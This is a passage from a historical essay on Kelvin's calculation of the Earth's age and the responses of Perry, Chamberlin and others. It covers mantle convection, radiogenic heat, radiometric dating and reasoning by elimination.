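Arthur Holmes gave an early version of that account. By the 1920s geologists were arguing over Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents had once formed a single mass and had since drifted apart. Wegener had much evidence that they had moved but could not convincingly explain what moved them. In a 1931 paper published by the Geological Society of Glasgow, Holmes proposed that heat from radioactive decay kept the mantle slowly turning over. A current rising under a continent would spread out sideways, pull the continent apart and leave new ocean floor in the gap. Where currents met and turned down, they would drag dense rock back into the mantle. Holmes regarded the scheme as speculative, since he had designed it to fit the facts and had no independent evidence for it.

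Most geologists and geophysicists were not persuaded. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys argued for decades that the Earth was too strong for continents to move through it. The evidence that changed minds came from the sea floor. In the early 1960s the American geologist Harry Hess suggested that new floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads away on both sides. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews used this spreading to explain the magnetic stripes on the sea floor. Lava takes on the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and the field reverses from time to time, so each side of a ridge carries the same sequence of stripes. By the end of the decade, plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of moving plates, was generally accepted.

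England, Molnar and Richter think that geologists could have accepted continental drift decades earlier if they had absorbed Perry's message. Opponents of drift argued that the solid Earth could not flow, which they could hardly have done if they had already accepted convection as the explanation for the geothermal gradient. This is plausible but hard to test, and one fact in their own article counts against it. Nineteenth-century geologists already believed that mountain ranges float on the denser mantle as icebergs float in water, which requires the mantle to flow. Many later geologists kept that belief and still rejected drift.

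Plate tectonics also changes Perry's picture. In a review of the rocky planets, Plesa, Maia and colleagues (2024) distinguish four ways such a planet can lose its heat, two of which bear on Perry's model. Under a "stagnant lid", the surface layer does not move, and heat crosses it only by conduction, as in Perry's model. Under plate tectonics, most of the heat escapes as hot rock comes up at the ridges, cools as it travels and sinks back into the mantle. As far as anyone knows, only the Earth has plate tectonics, so Perry's lid in its simple form suits other planets better than it suits the Earth.

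### Where Kelvin's formula works

Kelvin's model of a cooling half-space turned out to describe the ocean floor very well. Rock at a mid-ocean ridge starts hot throughout, cold sea water chills its top, and it loses heat upwards by conduction for tens of millions of years as the plate carries it away. Kelvin assumed almost exactly these conditions for the whole Earth. Geophysicists can check the model's result for the ocean floor because they know the floor's age from its magnetic stripes.

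The formula predicts that heat flow is inversely proportional to the square root of the floor's age. It also predicts the depth of the sea, because the plate contracts as it cools and the floor sinks in proportion to the square root of its age. The water is about 2,500 metres deep over a typical ridge. It is about 1,750 metres deeper than that over floor 25 million years old, and about 2,800 metres deeper over floor 64 million years old. England and his colleagues point out that a realistic model would need at least a dozen parameters, many of them poorly known. Kelvin's model needs only a few and fits most of the sea floor.

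The formula fails in two places. Near the ridges, the measured gradient is lower than predicted because sea water circulates through cracks in the young rock and carries heat away. Geophysicists can use the size of the shortfall to estimate how much water passes through. Plates also stop following the formula where the sea floor is older than about 80 or 90 million years. This suggests that a second, smaller scale of convection beneath the plates keeps supplying heat from below. Geophysicists can use this departure from the formula to estimate how thick the plates are.

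So the formula does give the time since a body of rock was last hot up to its surface. For the ocean floor, that is the time since it left the ridge. No ocean floor is much more than 200 million years old, because older floor has sunk back into the mantle. Kelvin's modern range of 24 million to 96 million years is close to the ages of much of the sea floor. The match is partly luck, because his readings came from mines on the continents, where the rock is often billions of years old and has a different thermal history.

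### The Earth's heat today

Plesa and her colleagues write that the mantle controls a planet's thermal history, and geophysicists now start from it when they reconstruct the Earth's cooling. They balance the heat that convection carries to the surface against the heat from radioactive decay and the heat the planet gives up as it cools. If decay supplies half of today's heat loss, the rest amounts to cooling of about 100 °C per billion years, by the same rough calculation as before. Lavas about 3 billion years old do indicate that the mantle was hotter then, by perhaps 150 to 250 °C.

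The mantle partly regulates its own temperature, because hot rock flows more easily than cooler rock, so a hotter mantle convects faster and loses its extra heat sooner. An Earth that began very hot and one that began less hot would be much alike after a billion years or so. This supports Perry's doubt that a physicist could calculate the Earth's age from cooling alone. The temperature gradient at the surface of a convecting planet gives little information about when cooling began, and the accepted age comes from radiometric dating.

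England, Molnar and Richter revived Perry's argument in *John Perry's neglected critique of Kelvin's age for the Earth (2007)*, published in the magazine *GSA Today* that January. In July the magazine carried a one-page dissenting comment by two geochemists at Washington University in St Louis, Hofmeister and Criss (2007), and England and his colleagues replied. Hofmeister and Criss had disagreed with most of their field about the Earth's heat budget since 2005. They put the total heat loss at about 31 million million watts, against the usual estimate of more than 40, because they trusted direct measurements on the young sea floor rather than replacing them with values from the half-space formula.

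That dispute is about how far to trust Kelvin's formula near the ridges. Its outcome would change estimates of how fast the Earth is cooling, but it would not restore Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age. If the Earth loses only 31 trillion watts, one degree of cooling supplies that heat for about 6 million years instead of nearly 5, so the planet's stored heat lasts even longer.

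## Did the discovery of radioactivity refute Kelvin?

The discovery of radioactivity led to the proof that Kelvin's figure was wrong, because radioactive elements decay at a steady rate that geologists can use to measure the Earth's age. The popular explanation of his mistake is instead that he did not know about the heat these elements give off as they decay, known as radiogenic heat, which keeps the Earth warm and so makes it look younger than it is. But adding this heat to Kelvin's calculation does not bring the age anywhere near 4.5 billion years.

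### A new source of heat

In March 1903 Pierre Curie and his assistant Albert Laborde announced that radium salts constantly give off heat. A gram of radium produces enough in an hour to melt more than its own weight of ice. Within months the astronomer William Wilson calculated that 3.6 grams of radium in each cubic metre of the Sun would supply all its heat. In October John Joly, who had estimated the age of the oceans from their salt, suggested that radioactivity might also account for some of the heat inside the Earth. He hoped that physicists would now "gladly" accept the hundred million years that geologists wanted.

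Early in 1904 two German schoolteachers, Julius Elster and Hans Geitel, found a surprising amount of radium in ordinary garden soil. According to Burchfield, the physicists Ernest Rutherford and C. Liebenow separately calculated that radium at that concentration throughout the Earth would produce more heat than the planet loses. Rutherford concluded that the geothermal gradient might have stayed the same for an indefinite time. If so, Kelvin's calculation gave at best a minimum age.

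Rutherford said this at the Royal Institution in London that spring, with Kelvin, then 79, in the audience. By Rutherford's later account, Kelvin fell asleep, but when the lecture reached the age of the Earth Rutherford saw "the old bird sit up, open an eye and cock a baleful glance". Rutherford then thought to say that Kelvin had limited the Earth's age "provided no new source of heat was discovered", and that this prophetic remark referred to radium, at which Kelvin beamed at him.

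The compliment was generous but inaccurate, because Kelvin's warning about unknown sources had concerned how long the Sun would go on shining. Kelvin also did not accept radium as the answer for long, if he ever did. Shortly after the lecture, he published a note suggesting that radium only passed on energy it picked up from waves in the ether. Rutherford's biographer Arthur Eve says Kelvin publicly gave up this idea later in 1904, and the physicist J. J. Thomson remembered him conceding in conversation that radium had made some of his assumptions untenable. But Kelvin never published a retraction. In 1906 he argued in letters to *The Times* that radium could not account for the heat of the Earth or the Sun, and he held that view until his death the next year.

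Eve also reports that Rutherford told the story many times. In American Scientist, England, Molnar and Richter suspect that people accepted its conclusion without checking because it was a good anecdote from an eminent physicist. Historians repeated the conclusion too. Burchfield, who wrote the standard history of the dispute, says that the discovery of radioactivity "destroyed the basis for Kelvin's calculations".

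### Adding the heat to Kelvin's calculation

Radiogenic heat would explain Kelvin's error only if including it in his calculation gave a very different age. We can test this using the Earth's present heat production, which England and his colleagues put at about 20 trillion watts, half of what the planet loses. Stevenson (2010) also gives about half in *A broader picture of Rutherford's geophysicists*, and adds that geophysicists still hotly debate the reason for that value.

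One way to measure how much of the Earth's heat comes from radioactivity is to count antineutrinos. Bellini, Ianni and colleagues (2014) explain in *Geo-neutrinos* that uranium, thorium and potassium emit these particles in a fixed proportion to the heat they release, and that nearly all of them pass straight out through the rock. Underground detectors in Italy and Japan catch a few from uranium and thorium, but those from potassium have too little energy for these detectors to register.

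Suppose that the radioactive elements are spread evenly, so that every cubic metre of rock produces heat at a rate A. In Kelvin's cooling half-space, this adds to the heat flowing out of each square metre of the surface an amount

q = 2A √(kt/π)

where k is the thermal diffusivity and t the time since cooling began. The quantity 2√(kt/π) is the thickness of rock whose heat has, in effect, had time to reach the surface. It is about 63 kilometres after 100 million years.

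The mantle has a volume of about 9 × 10²⁰ cubic metres, so 20 trillion watts spread through it is 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ watts per cubic metre. At that rate, a layer 63 kilometres thick produces 1.4 milliwatts per square metre. Bellini and colleagues put the Earth's total heat flow at about 46 trillion watts, which averages 90 milliwatts per square metre. The layer's radioactivity therefore supplies between one and two per cent of the heat flow that Kelvin had to explain. Subtracting it slightly reduces the temperature gradient in his formula, which raises the age by about three per cent, from 100 million years to 103 million.

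England and his colleagues reach the same result with a shorter argument. In 100 million years, conduction can draw heat only from the outer 100 kilometres of the Earth. This layer makes up about 5 per cent of the mantle, so it produces about 5 per cent of the radiogenic heat, or some 2 per cent of the heat the Earth loses. They report that a careful calculation using the detailed distribution of the heating confirms this.

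Radioactivity contributes more to the surface heat flow as the planet ages, because heat has time to arrive from deeper down. After 4.5 billion years, the Earth's true age, radioactivity at today's rate of heat production would supply about 9 milliwatts per square metre. Heat left over from an Earth that started 1,300 °C hotter than its surface would supply 6 more. The rocks were roughly four times as radioactive when the Earth formed, and allowing for this raises the total to about 23 milliwatts per square metre, a quarter of the observed flow. If the Earth had lost its heat only by conduction, it would therefore be far colder near the surface than it is, even with radioactivity.

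### Heat from the crust

Spreading the radioactive heat evenly through the Earth understates the case for the popular story, because uranium and thorium are concentrated in the continental crust. The English physicist Robert Strutt discovered this in 1905 and 1906. He found that igneous rocks are 50 to 60 times as radioactive as the Earth would need to be, on average, to replace the heat it loses. If the interior were that radioactive, the planet would be heating up rapidly, so Strutt concluded that all the radioactive material must lie in a crust about 45 miles thick, a result he considered incredible but inescapable.

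Heat from the crust has only a short way to travel, so most of what a 40-kilometre crust produces reaches the surface within about 50 million years. It therefore affects the gradient that miners measure even on Kelvin's timescale. If the crust supplies a fraction f of that gradient, the cooling of the Earth has to explain only the remaining 1 − f. Kelvin's formula divides by the square of the gradient, so the age grows by a factor of 1/(1 − f)². The table applies this factor to the range of 24 million to 96 million years that modern measurements give without radioactivity.

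| Share of the gradient due to the crust | Age multiplied by | Age of the Earth by Kelvin's method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 24 to 96 million years |
| One quarter | 1.8 | 43 to 170 million years |
| One half | 4 | 96 to 380 million years |
| Three quarters | 16 | 380 million to 1.5 billion years |
| 85 per cent | 44 | 1.1 to 4.3 billion years |

Radioactivity in the crust supplies about half of the heat flowing out of an average continent. Geophysicists commonly estimate that the continental crust produces around 7 trillion watts, or some 35 milliwatts per square metre, and the average heat flow through the continents is about 65. With the crust's share subtracted, the calculated age is at most 380 million years, less than a tenth of the true figure. In the oldest and coldest parts of the continents the crust's share is larger, and only about 15 milliwatts per square metre comes up from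 the mantle. If cooling alone supplied that heat, the calculated age would still be only about 700 million years.

These results allow an older Earth than a graph in American Scientist does. The graph shows that ages above 100 million years remain incompatible with the measured temperature gradient even when radioactivity is included. Its caption refers to heating in the mantle, which would explain the difference. Including radioactive heat from the crust makes Kelvin's age limit several times higher, but with or without it, his method rules out an Earth 4.5 billion years old.

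Rutherford and Strutt did not know how the heat was distributed. If all of it had come from the crust, as Strutt's measurements suggested, the temperature gradient would have contained no information about the Earth's age, and Kelvin's formula would have set no limit on it. Physicists in 1906 therefore had good reason to stop trusting the limit, but better measurements of the Earth's radioactivity have since refuted their explanation of what was wrong with it.

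Kelvin's Earth already had plenty of heat without radioactivity. By the figures in *Radiogenic Heating and Rocky Planet Dynamos* (2020), gravity released about 40 million joules per kilogram as a planet of the Earth's mass came together, while long-lived radioactive elements have released about 1 million since then. The heat from gravity arrived within the first few million years and much of it soon escaped to space, so the paper holds that radioactivity matters more for a planet's later geological history. The radioactive heat would be enough to warm the whole planet by about 1,000 °C. But most of it is released too deep for conduction to bring it to the surface, which was also the problem with the original heat in Kelvin's model.

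Stevenson, a planetary scientist, thinks Kelvin's main error was assuming that the Earth loses heat only by conduction. He thinks Kelvin could have got a roughly correct answer by dividing the Earth's total heat by the rate at which it loses heat, which gives around 10 billion years with modern figures. This is how long the heat would last at today's rate, not the Earth's age, but it is the right order of magnitude, and the method needs no model of how the heat moves.

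### The limit from the Sun remained

Even if radioactivity had invalidated the cooling calculation, Kelvin's argument from the Sun would still have stood. The physicist Frederick Lindemann made this point in a defence of Kelvin that *Scientific American* printed in 1915. He accepted that radioactive elements had "invalidated completely" the argument from underground temperatures. But he argued that sunlight keeps the Earth's surface warm, and that contraction could have kept the Sun shining for only about 18 million years. A Sun made entirely of uranium would have lasted a "paltry" 5 million years longer.

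Some physicists had hoped that the Sun's heat sped up radioactive decay. Lindemann answered that atoms would have enough energy to affect decay only at tens of billions of degrees. His objection was correct, but it does not apply to fusion.

Stacey (2000), in *Kelvin's age of the Earth paradox revisited*, argues that the real problem was the Sun. He says the assumptions behind the cooling calculation were so insecure that few people would have taken it seriously if it had not matched Kelvin's estimate of the Sun's age, and that this solar limit discouraged anyone from rethinking it. On this view, neither radioactivity nor Perry's convection could have resolved the conflict between physics and geology, which lasted until physicists identified fusion as the Sun's source of energy in the 1930s. Kelvin's reply to Perry, in which he fell back on the Sun, supports Stacey's account of why the cooling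 estimate lasted. England and his colleagues address a different question, what was wrong with that estimate, and Stacey does not dispute that the Earth could have been old and still had the high temperature gradient Kelvin used.

### Radioactive elements as a clock

Rutherford also had the idea that led to the right age for the Earth. By 1904 he was convinced that radioactive decay produces helium, and he suggested that the helium trapped in a mineral might show the mineral's age. Bertram Boltwood, a chemist at Yale, noticed that uranium ores always contain lead and proposed in 1905 that uranium finally turns into lead. Rutherford supported him with arithmetic. If a uranium atom, then thought to weigh 238.5 units, loses eight helium atoms of 4 units each, 206.5 units remain, which is close to 206.9, the accepted atomic weight of lead.

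Finding a rock's age from how much of a radioactive element in it has decayed is called radiometric dating. The age is

t = (1/λ) ln(1 + D/P)

where P is the number of uranium atoms left in the mineral, D is the number of lead atoms they have produced, and λ is the fraction of the uranium that decays each year. For the common form of uranium λ is about 1.55 × 10⁻¹⁰, which means that half of any quantity decays in 4.5 billion years. A mineral with one new lead atom for every ten uranium atoms is therefore about 610 million years old. The formula does not involve the temperature gradient or any other property of the Earth's interior. It requires that the mineral has neither gained nor lost uranium or lead, and that any lead present from the start has been subtracted.

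The first investigators had to guess at much of this. They had no direct measurement of how fast uranium decays, and they disagreed about whether thorium also turns into lead. The table gives their main results, mostly as Burchfield reports them.

| Investigator | Method | Material | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rutherford, 1906 | Helium | A few radioactive ores | At least 400 million years |
| Boltwood, 1907 | Lead | 43 minerals | 410 million to 2.2 billion years |
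| Strutt, 1908–1910 | Helium | Fossil-bearing nodules, Carboniferous | 141 million years |
| Strutt, 1908–1910 | Helium | Zircon crystals, early Palaeozoic | 321 million years |
| Strutt, 1908–1910 | Helium | Crystals from some of the oldest rocks | More than 700 million years |
| Holmes, 1911 | Lead | Carboniferous minerals | 340 million years |
| Holmes, 1911 | Lead | Oldest Precambrian minerals | 1.64 billion years |

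Strutt knew that his helium ages were too low, because helium is a gas and some of the nodules in his laboratory lost it faster than their radium produced it. The Carboniferous period lasted from about 359 to 299 million years ago, so the nodules gave less than half the true age. Strutt's student Arthur Holmes took up Boltwood's lead method, which nobody else had pursued for several years, and his figure for the Carboniferous was correct.

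### More time than the geologists had asked for

Geologists had complained for decades that Kelvin gave them too little time, but few welcomed Boltwood's billions of years. Most ignored the new ages. Joly opposed them openly, as did George Becker of the United States Geological Survey.

Joly had used radioactive heat to argue that the Earth could be as old as his own estimate of about 100 million years, but he resisted a much greater age. In 1911 he calculated that if the lead ages were right, rivers must now carry salt to the sea 14 times as fast as their past average, which he thought absurd. He also thought it unlikely that the estimates from salt and from sediment were both too low by about the same amount. They were, because the sea loses salt and the record of strata has gaps. Joly had seen the discovery of an unsuspected process undermine Kelvin's physics, and he asked whether another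 might undermine the new ages. This was a reasonable question, but when he searched the lead method for errors, he found none large enough to explain the difference.

The only explanation Joly could see was that uranium might once have decayed faster, a guess he could test. Specks of uranium in some minerals are surrounded by tiny dark spheres, called pleochroic halos, where helium atoms shot out by the decay have damaged the crystal. Elements that decay faster shoot these atoms out with more energy, so faster decay in the past should have left larger halos in old minerals. Joly thought for a time that he had found evidence of this, but later investigators found that uranium halos in very old rocks are the same size as those in younger ones.

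Becker was more dogmatic. In 1908 he revised Kelvin's cooling calculation, arrived at 60 million years, and doubted that further research would change the result by more than 5 million. He attributed no more than a tenth of the Earth's heat loss to radioactivity. He wrote that geologists would accept a radioactive method only if its ages were "of the same order of magnitude" as those from geology, which prevented the method from correcting the geological ages. Burchfield thinks that Becker's attacks helped stop American work on radiometric dating for nearly a decade.

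Holmes kept refining the method, and his view was largely accepted by 1931, when the United States National Research Council published a report on the age of the Earth. He wrote more than 300 pages of the report and concluded that the Earth was probably between 1.6 billion and 3 billion years old.

According to *The Age of the Earth in the Twentieth Century* (2007), the improved dates for the Earth in the 1940s conflicted with the theory of the expanding universe. The rate of expansion that Edwin Hubble had measured implied a universe about 2 billion years old, younger than some estimates for the Earth. This time the astronomers had to revise their estimate, because they had underestimated the distances to the galaxies.

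### The age of the meteorites

Dating the oldest known rock gives only a minimum age for the Earth, since erosion and later melting have destroyed the first crust. The American geochemist Clair Patterson dated meteorites instead, assuming that they formed together with the planets and have changed little since.

He relied on two kinds of uranium. Uranium-238 turns slowly into lead-206, while uranium-235 turns into lead-207 more than six times as fast. A third kind of lead, lead-204, does not come from radioactive decay, so it serves as a fixed standard of comparison. If several bodies formed at the same time from the same material, those with more uranium now contain more lead-206 and lead-207. On a plot of the ratio of lead-207 to lead-204 against the ratio of lead-206 to lead-204, the bodies fall on a straight line whose slope depends only on their age.

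Patterson measured the lead in three stone meteorites and two iron ones. The iron meteorites contain almost no uranium, so their lead is nearly the same as when the solar system formed. The measurements from all five lay on one line, which gave an age of 4.55 billion years, with an uncertainty of 70 million. Lead from sediment on the floor of the Pacific, which is a fair average of the Earth's surface rocks, fell on the same line. This suggested that the Earth formed at the same time as the meteorites and from the same material. Patterson announced an age of 4.5 billion years in 1953 and published his full paper in 1956. Bellini and colleagues give 4.568 billion years for the oldest solid material in the solar system, so later work has hardly changed his result.

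Patterson's measurement shows that Kelvin's answer was about 45 times too small, but not which of his assumptions was wrong. In 1956 most geologists accepted that the Earth was billions of years old but still doubted that the mantle moves. They could explain the measured gradient only by attributing it to radioactivity, which the calculations above show cannot account for it. Stevenson points out that an Earth with no radioactive heat would very likely still convect, slowly losing the heat from its formation. Nobody could have dated such a planet by its uranium, and Kelvin's method would still have greatly underestimated its age.

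## Was Kelvin unreasonable, given what he knew?

Kelvin had good reasons for his 1862 estimate, and he gave it wide limits because he knew his data were poor. His position in the 1890s is harder to defend. He narrowed his limits even though several scientists had questioned his picture of the Earth's interior and he had admitted to Perry that the cooling argument might allow an age ten times his old upper limit.

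### How the limits changed

Kelvin gave his last major address on the subject, *The Age of the Earth as an Abode Fitted for Life*, to the Victoria Institute in June 1897. He narrowed his old range of 20 to 400 million years to 20 to 40 million, and thought the true figure was probably much nearer 20 million.

| Date | What Kelvin was dating | His limits | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1862 | The solid crust | 20 to 400 million years | First estimate |
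| 1862 | Sunlight | Probably under 100 million years, almost certainly under 500 million | First estimate |
| 1887 | Sunlight | About 20 million years | New measurement of the Sun's output |
| December 1894 | The solid crust | Perhaps up to 4,000 million years, on underground heat alone | Perry's private criticism |
| March 1895 | The solid crust | About 24 million years | Clarence King's calculation from new melting experiments |
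| June 1897 | The solid crust | 20 to 40 million years | More measurements of hot rock |

Kelvin complained in the address that London newspapers had used his shrinking figures to show that physicists contradicted themselves. He was right that the figures were consistent. If the Sun has shone for less than 30 million years, it has also shone for less than 500 million. But his limits were becoming less accurate. His upper limit for the age of the crust was about 11 times too low in 1862 and more than 110 times too low in 1897.

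King's 1893 estimate did most to narrow the range. His colleague Carl Barus had measured how diabase melts, and King used the results to limit the possible starting temperatures. If the Earth had started too hot, a layer of rock below the crust would still be molten today. King ruled this out because the tides showed that the Earth was rigid, and he concluded that "we have no warrant for extending the earth's age beyond 24 millions of years". In Kelvin's formula, with his original diffusivity and gradient, that age corresponds to a starting temperature of roughly 1,900 °C, about half what Kelvin had used.

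The new experiments improved on Kelvin's work by replacing his guess about melting rock with a measurement. But they gave no evidence about whether heat moves through the deep Earth by conduction alone. King rejected older ages that were inconsistent with a solid interior, so his result depended on that assumption more heavily than Kelvin's had. Kelvin described what the lower melting temperature would imply "with no other change of assumptions". The only large uncertainty he still mentioned in the cooling calculation was how much less well rock conducts heat when hot, and he expected resolving it to lower the estimated age.

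The entry for December 1894 does not fit the trend. In his reply to Perry, as Burchfield reports, Kelvin conceded that underground heat alone might put the upper limit at 4,000 million years instead of 400 million, but he insisted that the Sun's age still limited the Earth's to a few score million years. He joked that his own estimate had been 100 million, which was all that Geikie wanted, and that he would be "exceedingly frightened to meet him now with only 20 million in my mouth". Three months later he published an estimate of 24 million years. Weber's measurements had by then removed the reason Perry first gave for high conductivity at depth, but they did not affect the argument from convection. Kelvin did not mention Perry in the 1897 address.

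### Criticism before Perry

Other scientists had questioned the cooling calculation long before Perry. In 1878 the English geologist T. Mellard Reade showed that small changes in Kelvin's data and assumed conditions could give ages from 25 million to 1.6 billion years. Osmond Fisher, a clergyman and early geophysicist, argued in *Physics of the Earth's Crust* (1881) that a thin crust lies on a plastic layer, and that the limits on the Earth's age would be invalid if the interior was not solid. The next year he complained that mathematical physicists chose hypotheses "suited to the exigencies of some powerful method of analysis" and then told geologists to disbelieve their senses.

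Fisher's complaint was only partly fair. Assuming a solid interior did suit Fourier's method, but Kelvin also had evidence for it, and no one at the time could have calculated how heat moves in a slowly flowing mantle.

Robert Woodward, an astronomer who served as chief geographer of the United States Geological Survey, rejected three of the four assumptions he identified in Kelvin's calculation. He still thought Kelvin's hypothesis was the best anyone could then frame, but judged that "the odds are against its correctness". Woodward was more careful than Kelvin because he saw that the best available explanation may still be more likely wrong than right.

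The American geologist William McGee proposed that geologists borrow the engineer's factor of safety, the margin by which a builder makes a bridge stronger than it needs to be, and that this factor should grow with the age of the rocks. In 1893 he gave a mean age of 6 billion years for the Earth, with limits of 10 million and 5 trillion years. That range includes the true age, but it is so wide that it excludes almost nothing anyone had proposed, so it could not have settled any of the disputes between Kelvin and the geologists.

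### Chamberlin's reply

The journal *Science* reprinted Kelvin's address in May 1899. That summer Thomas Chrowder Chamberlin, a geologist and professor at the University of Chicago, answered it in a two-part article, *Lord Kelvin's Address on the Age of the Earth*. He thanked Kelvin for ending the "reckless drafts on the bank of time" of the early uniformitarians. He then objected to the tone of the address, citing phrases such as "certain truth" and "half an hour after solidification", and warned against "an elaborate and elegant mathematical process built upon unfortified premises".

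Chamberlin first attacked the premise that Kelvin had called a "very sure assumption", that the Earth's surface was once a white-hot liquid. Both men thought that the Earth had formed from meteorites. Chamberlin pointed out that its temperature would then depend on how often they fell. If they all fell at once, the Earth would melt, but if they fell as rarely as they do now, each would lose its heat to space before the next arrived, and the surface would stay cool. Nobody had calculated the rate, so Kelvin could not be sure that the Earth had started molten.

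Chamberlin offered an alternative, which he did not claim to have proved. An Earth that grew slowly would stay solid, with metal scattered through the rock. The metal would gradually sink and the rock would rise, releasing heat for as long as the process lasted. The astronomer Forest Ray Moulton calculated for him that if 40 per cent of the Earth were metal, gathering it all at the centre would warm the whole planet by more than 3,000 °C. Chamberlin added that the rising material would carry heat towards the surface, in "a species of slow convection".

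Chamberlin was wrong to doubt that the Earth began molten. Geologists now think that violent impacts melted much of the young Earth. He also proposed that sinking metal kept the planet warm, but they think most of the metal reached the centre within some tens of millions of years, too early to have done so. His idea of slow convection in a mostly solid Earth was closer to the modern account of the mantle than the molten interior that Perry mainly had in mind. However, Chamberlin thought that differences in composition drove the movement, and geophysicists now attribute it mostly to differences in temperature.

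Chamberlin objected, much as Perry had, that the Sun's present output gives its age only if the output has always been the same. He also asked whether anyone knew enough about matter under the conditions inside the Sun to rule out "unrecognized sources of heat". He wrote that no careful chemist would deny that atoms might have "locked up in them energies of the first order of magnitude", or that the Sun's centre might release some of that energy.

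Chamberlin had no measurement to support this, though it reads like a forecast of nuclear fusion. Henri Becquerel had discovered radioactivity in 1896, but nobody had yet measured its heat. Chamberlin did have two reasons to doubt that contraction was the Sun's only source of heat. The inside of the Sun was far hotter and denser than anything a laboratory could test, and scientists had already accepted and abandoned two other explanations, chemical burning and falling meteors. These were good reasons to leave the Sun's age open, and Kelvin could have given them too.

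### A missing discovery and a neglected process

Kelvin's calculations left out fusion and convection for different reasons. Most of the physics needed to understand fusion was developed after he died. He could only have qualified his conclusion about the Sun's past by allowing for an unknown source of energy, as he had done for its future.

Convection was familiar physics. Kelvin himself had applied it to the molten Earth, and Fisher and Perry both told physicists that it might still be happening. Kelvin had some reason to resist them, because they usually pictured liquid or partly liquid rock, and the tides were evidence against that. His own picture in 1897, of solid rock perhaps surrounding a large space of liquid iron and other metals, was close to the modern one, but he wrongly assumed that solid rock stays still.

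Kelvin could have known better than to assume that solid rock cannot flow, though the evidence was less clear than it looks now. James David Forbes, whose temperature measurements Kelvin used to calculate the diffusivity of Edinburgh rock, had shown in the 1840s that glaciers flow like a very thick liquid, although ice is a crystalline solid. Kelvin's brother James explained this by ice melting under pressure and freezing again, so it did not obviously apply to cold, dry rock. Perry's example, cobbler's wax, did not obviously apply either, because wax is not crystalline.

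Kelvin was wrong about the Earth's age mostly because he dismissed a known process, and wrong about the Sun's age because the relevant physics had not yet been discovered. After December 1894 he relied on the Sun's age to limit the Earth's, so the missing physics did help keep him confident. But the Sun was then his only strong argument for a young Earth, and geologists had a large body of evidence that it was older. He could have taken the conflict as a sign that something was wrong with the theory of the Sun, but he did not.

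### Alternatives that nobody has thought of

Kelvin reached his theory of the Sun by eliminating the other sources of heat he could think of. This kind of reasoning works only if the true explanation is among the candidates. The American philosopher Kyle Stanford examined it in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, arguing that scientists have repeatedly accepted one theory without thinking of others that fitted their evidence just as well and that later scientists came to prefer. One of his main examples is heredity, where Darwin and his successors failed to think of the kinds of explanation that biologists later adopted. Stanford calls these missing theories unconceived alternatives, and he concludes that there are probably some for present theories about things remote from experience too.

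Fusion was an unconceived alternative for Kelvin in 1862, but by 1895 Perry had suggested convection inside the Earth to him in print. Stanford's argument gives a reason to suspect that a list of alternatives is incomplete, so it could not have helped someone who had the right answer on the list and rejected it. It also gives a reason to doubt any argument by elimination about remote matters, including the sound ones. Chamberlin's remarks about conditions inside the Sun were more useful because they concerned the particular place where an unknown source of heat might be.

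In *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015), Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger use probability theory to prove that, under fairly weak conditions, failing to find a rival theory can count as evidence for the theory scientists already have. Scientists must be unsure how many alternatives exist, and a larger number of alternatives must make it less likely both that a search would find none and that the accepted theory is right. A failed search then suggests that there are few alternatives, which makes the accepted theory more probable.

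Physicists' failure to find another source of the Sun's heat in the 1860s was evidence that none existed, but its strength depended on how likely they were to find one if it did. Suppose, for illustration, that a physicist in 1862 gave even odds that contraction was the only adequate source. If physicists had an 80 per cent chance of finding any other source that existed, their failure would raise the probability to about 83 per cent. If they had only a 5 per cent chance, it would rise to about 51 per cent. The second case is much nearer to the truth, since the clue that led to fusion came from weighing atoms in 1920, so their failure was very weak evidence that there was no other source.

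The argument supports Kelvin even less on the age of the Earth, because it assumes that nobody has found an alternative, and somebody had found one for the cooling calculation.

### How scientists received Perry

Perry's argument received more attention than many accounts suggest. Burchfield describes the reaction in 1895 as "immediate and generally favorable". Geikie welcomed the new assumptions as a definite alternative, though he saw that Perry still had to establish them. Edward Poulton, who had been among those urging Perry to write, consulted him and then explained his case at length to the British Association in 1896. Fisher accepted Kelvin's point that the evidence did not support a highly conducting interior, but repeated that convection currents would raise the estimate of the Earth's age in much the same way. England, Molnar and Richter write in American Scientist that everyone,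 it seems, missed Perry's point about rock that is rigid over a short time and fluid over a long one, although Fisher did at least understand the part about convection.

But geologists did not need most of the time that Perry offered. Geikie wrote that they would be quite content with 100 million years. William Sollas, the professor of geology at Oxford, took the quarrel among physicists as a reason to return to the strata, and estimated that less than 17 million years had passed since the Cambrian began. For both men, it was enough that Perry had shown physicists could be wrong, which freed geologists from the physicists' lowest limits, so neither had any reason to work out how heat moves through the mantle. Eight years later, radium seemed to free geologists from those limits too, this time with the support of a measurement.

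Deference also played a part, even for Perry. In 1890 he had said that the assumptions, data and mathematics of the cooling calculation were perfectly sound. According to American Scientist, he revered Kelvin, disliked disputes and soon went back to his many other interests. Huxley, who had argued with Kelvin as an equal in 1869, wrote in 1894 that he would "not presume to question anything" Kelvin had to say about the physics. Such deference is often reasonable, because a zoologist has no good way to check a calculation about heat. But Huxley was deferring on the state of the Earth's interior, about which he had once asked a good question.

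Few people could judge both sides. Geologists knew the evidence for a long past but could not find the fault in the physics. Most physicists could have followed Perry's mathematics, but they knew the geological evidence poorly. Tait asked Perry how anyone could choose between Perry's conditions and Kelvin's when there were no data to test either. Perry answered that Kelvin's case was lost as soon as someone showed that other conditions were possible. Tait's question would have been fair if both men had only been offering best guesses, but Kelvin had claimed to set a limit on the Earth's age.

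### Later judgements

Wilson says Kelvin's fame delayed any examination of his assumptions until 1894. This is too strong, because Reade and Fisher had examined them before then, though their objections made little difference to Kelvin. When Fisher criticised King's calculation, it was Barus and the geologist George Becker who replied.

Burchfield is more sympathetic. He notes that Kelvin's belief that the solar system condensed from a cloud of gas was no more speculative than Chamberlin's alternative, and in some ways simpler. He criticizes the confidence of the 1897 address, where, he writes, "gone were the allowances for uncertainty". This is a little harsh, because Kelvin said openly that he was guessing the latent heat when he calculated that an ocean of lava 40 kilometres deep would freeze in twelve years, and he refused to publish a closer age for the Earth until someone had measured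 how well hot rock conducts heat. But he made no such allowance for movement in the interior, which mattered far more than either.

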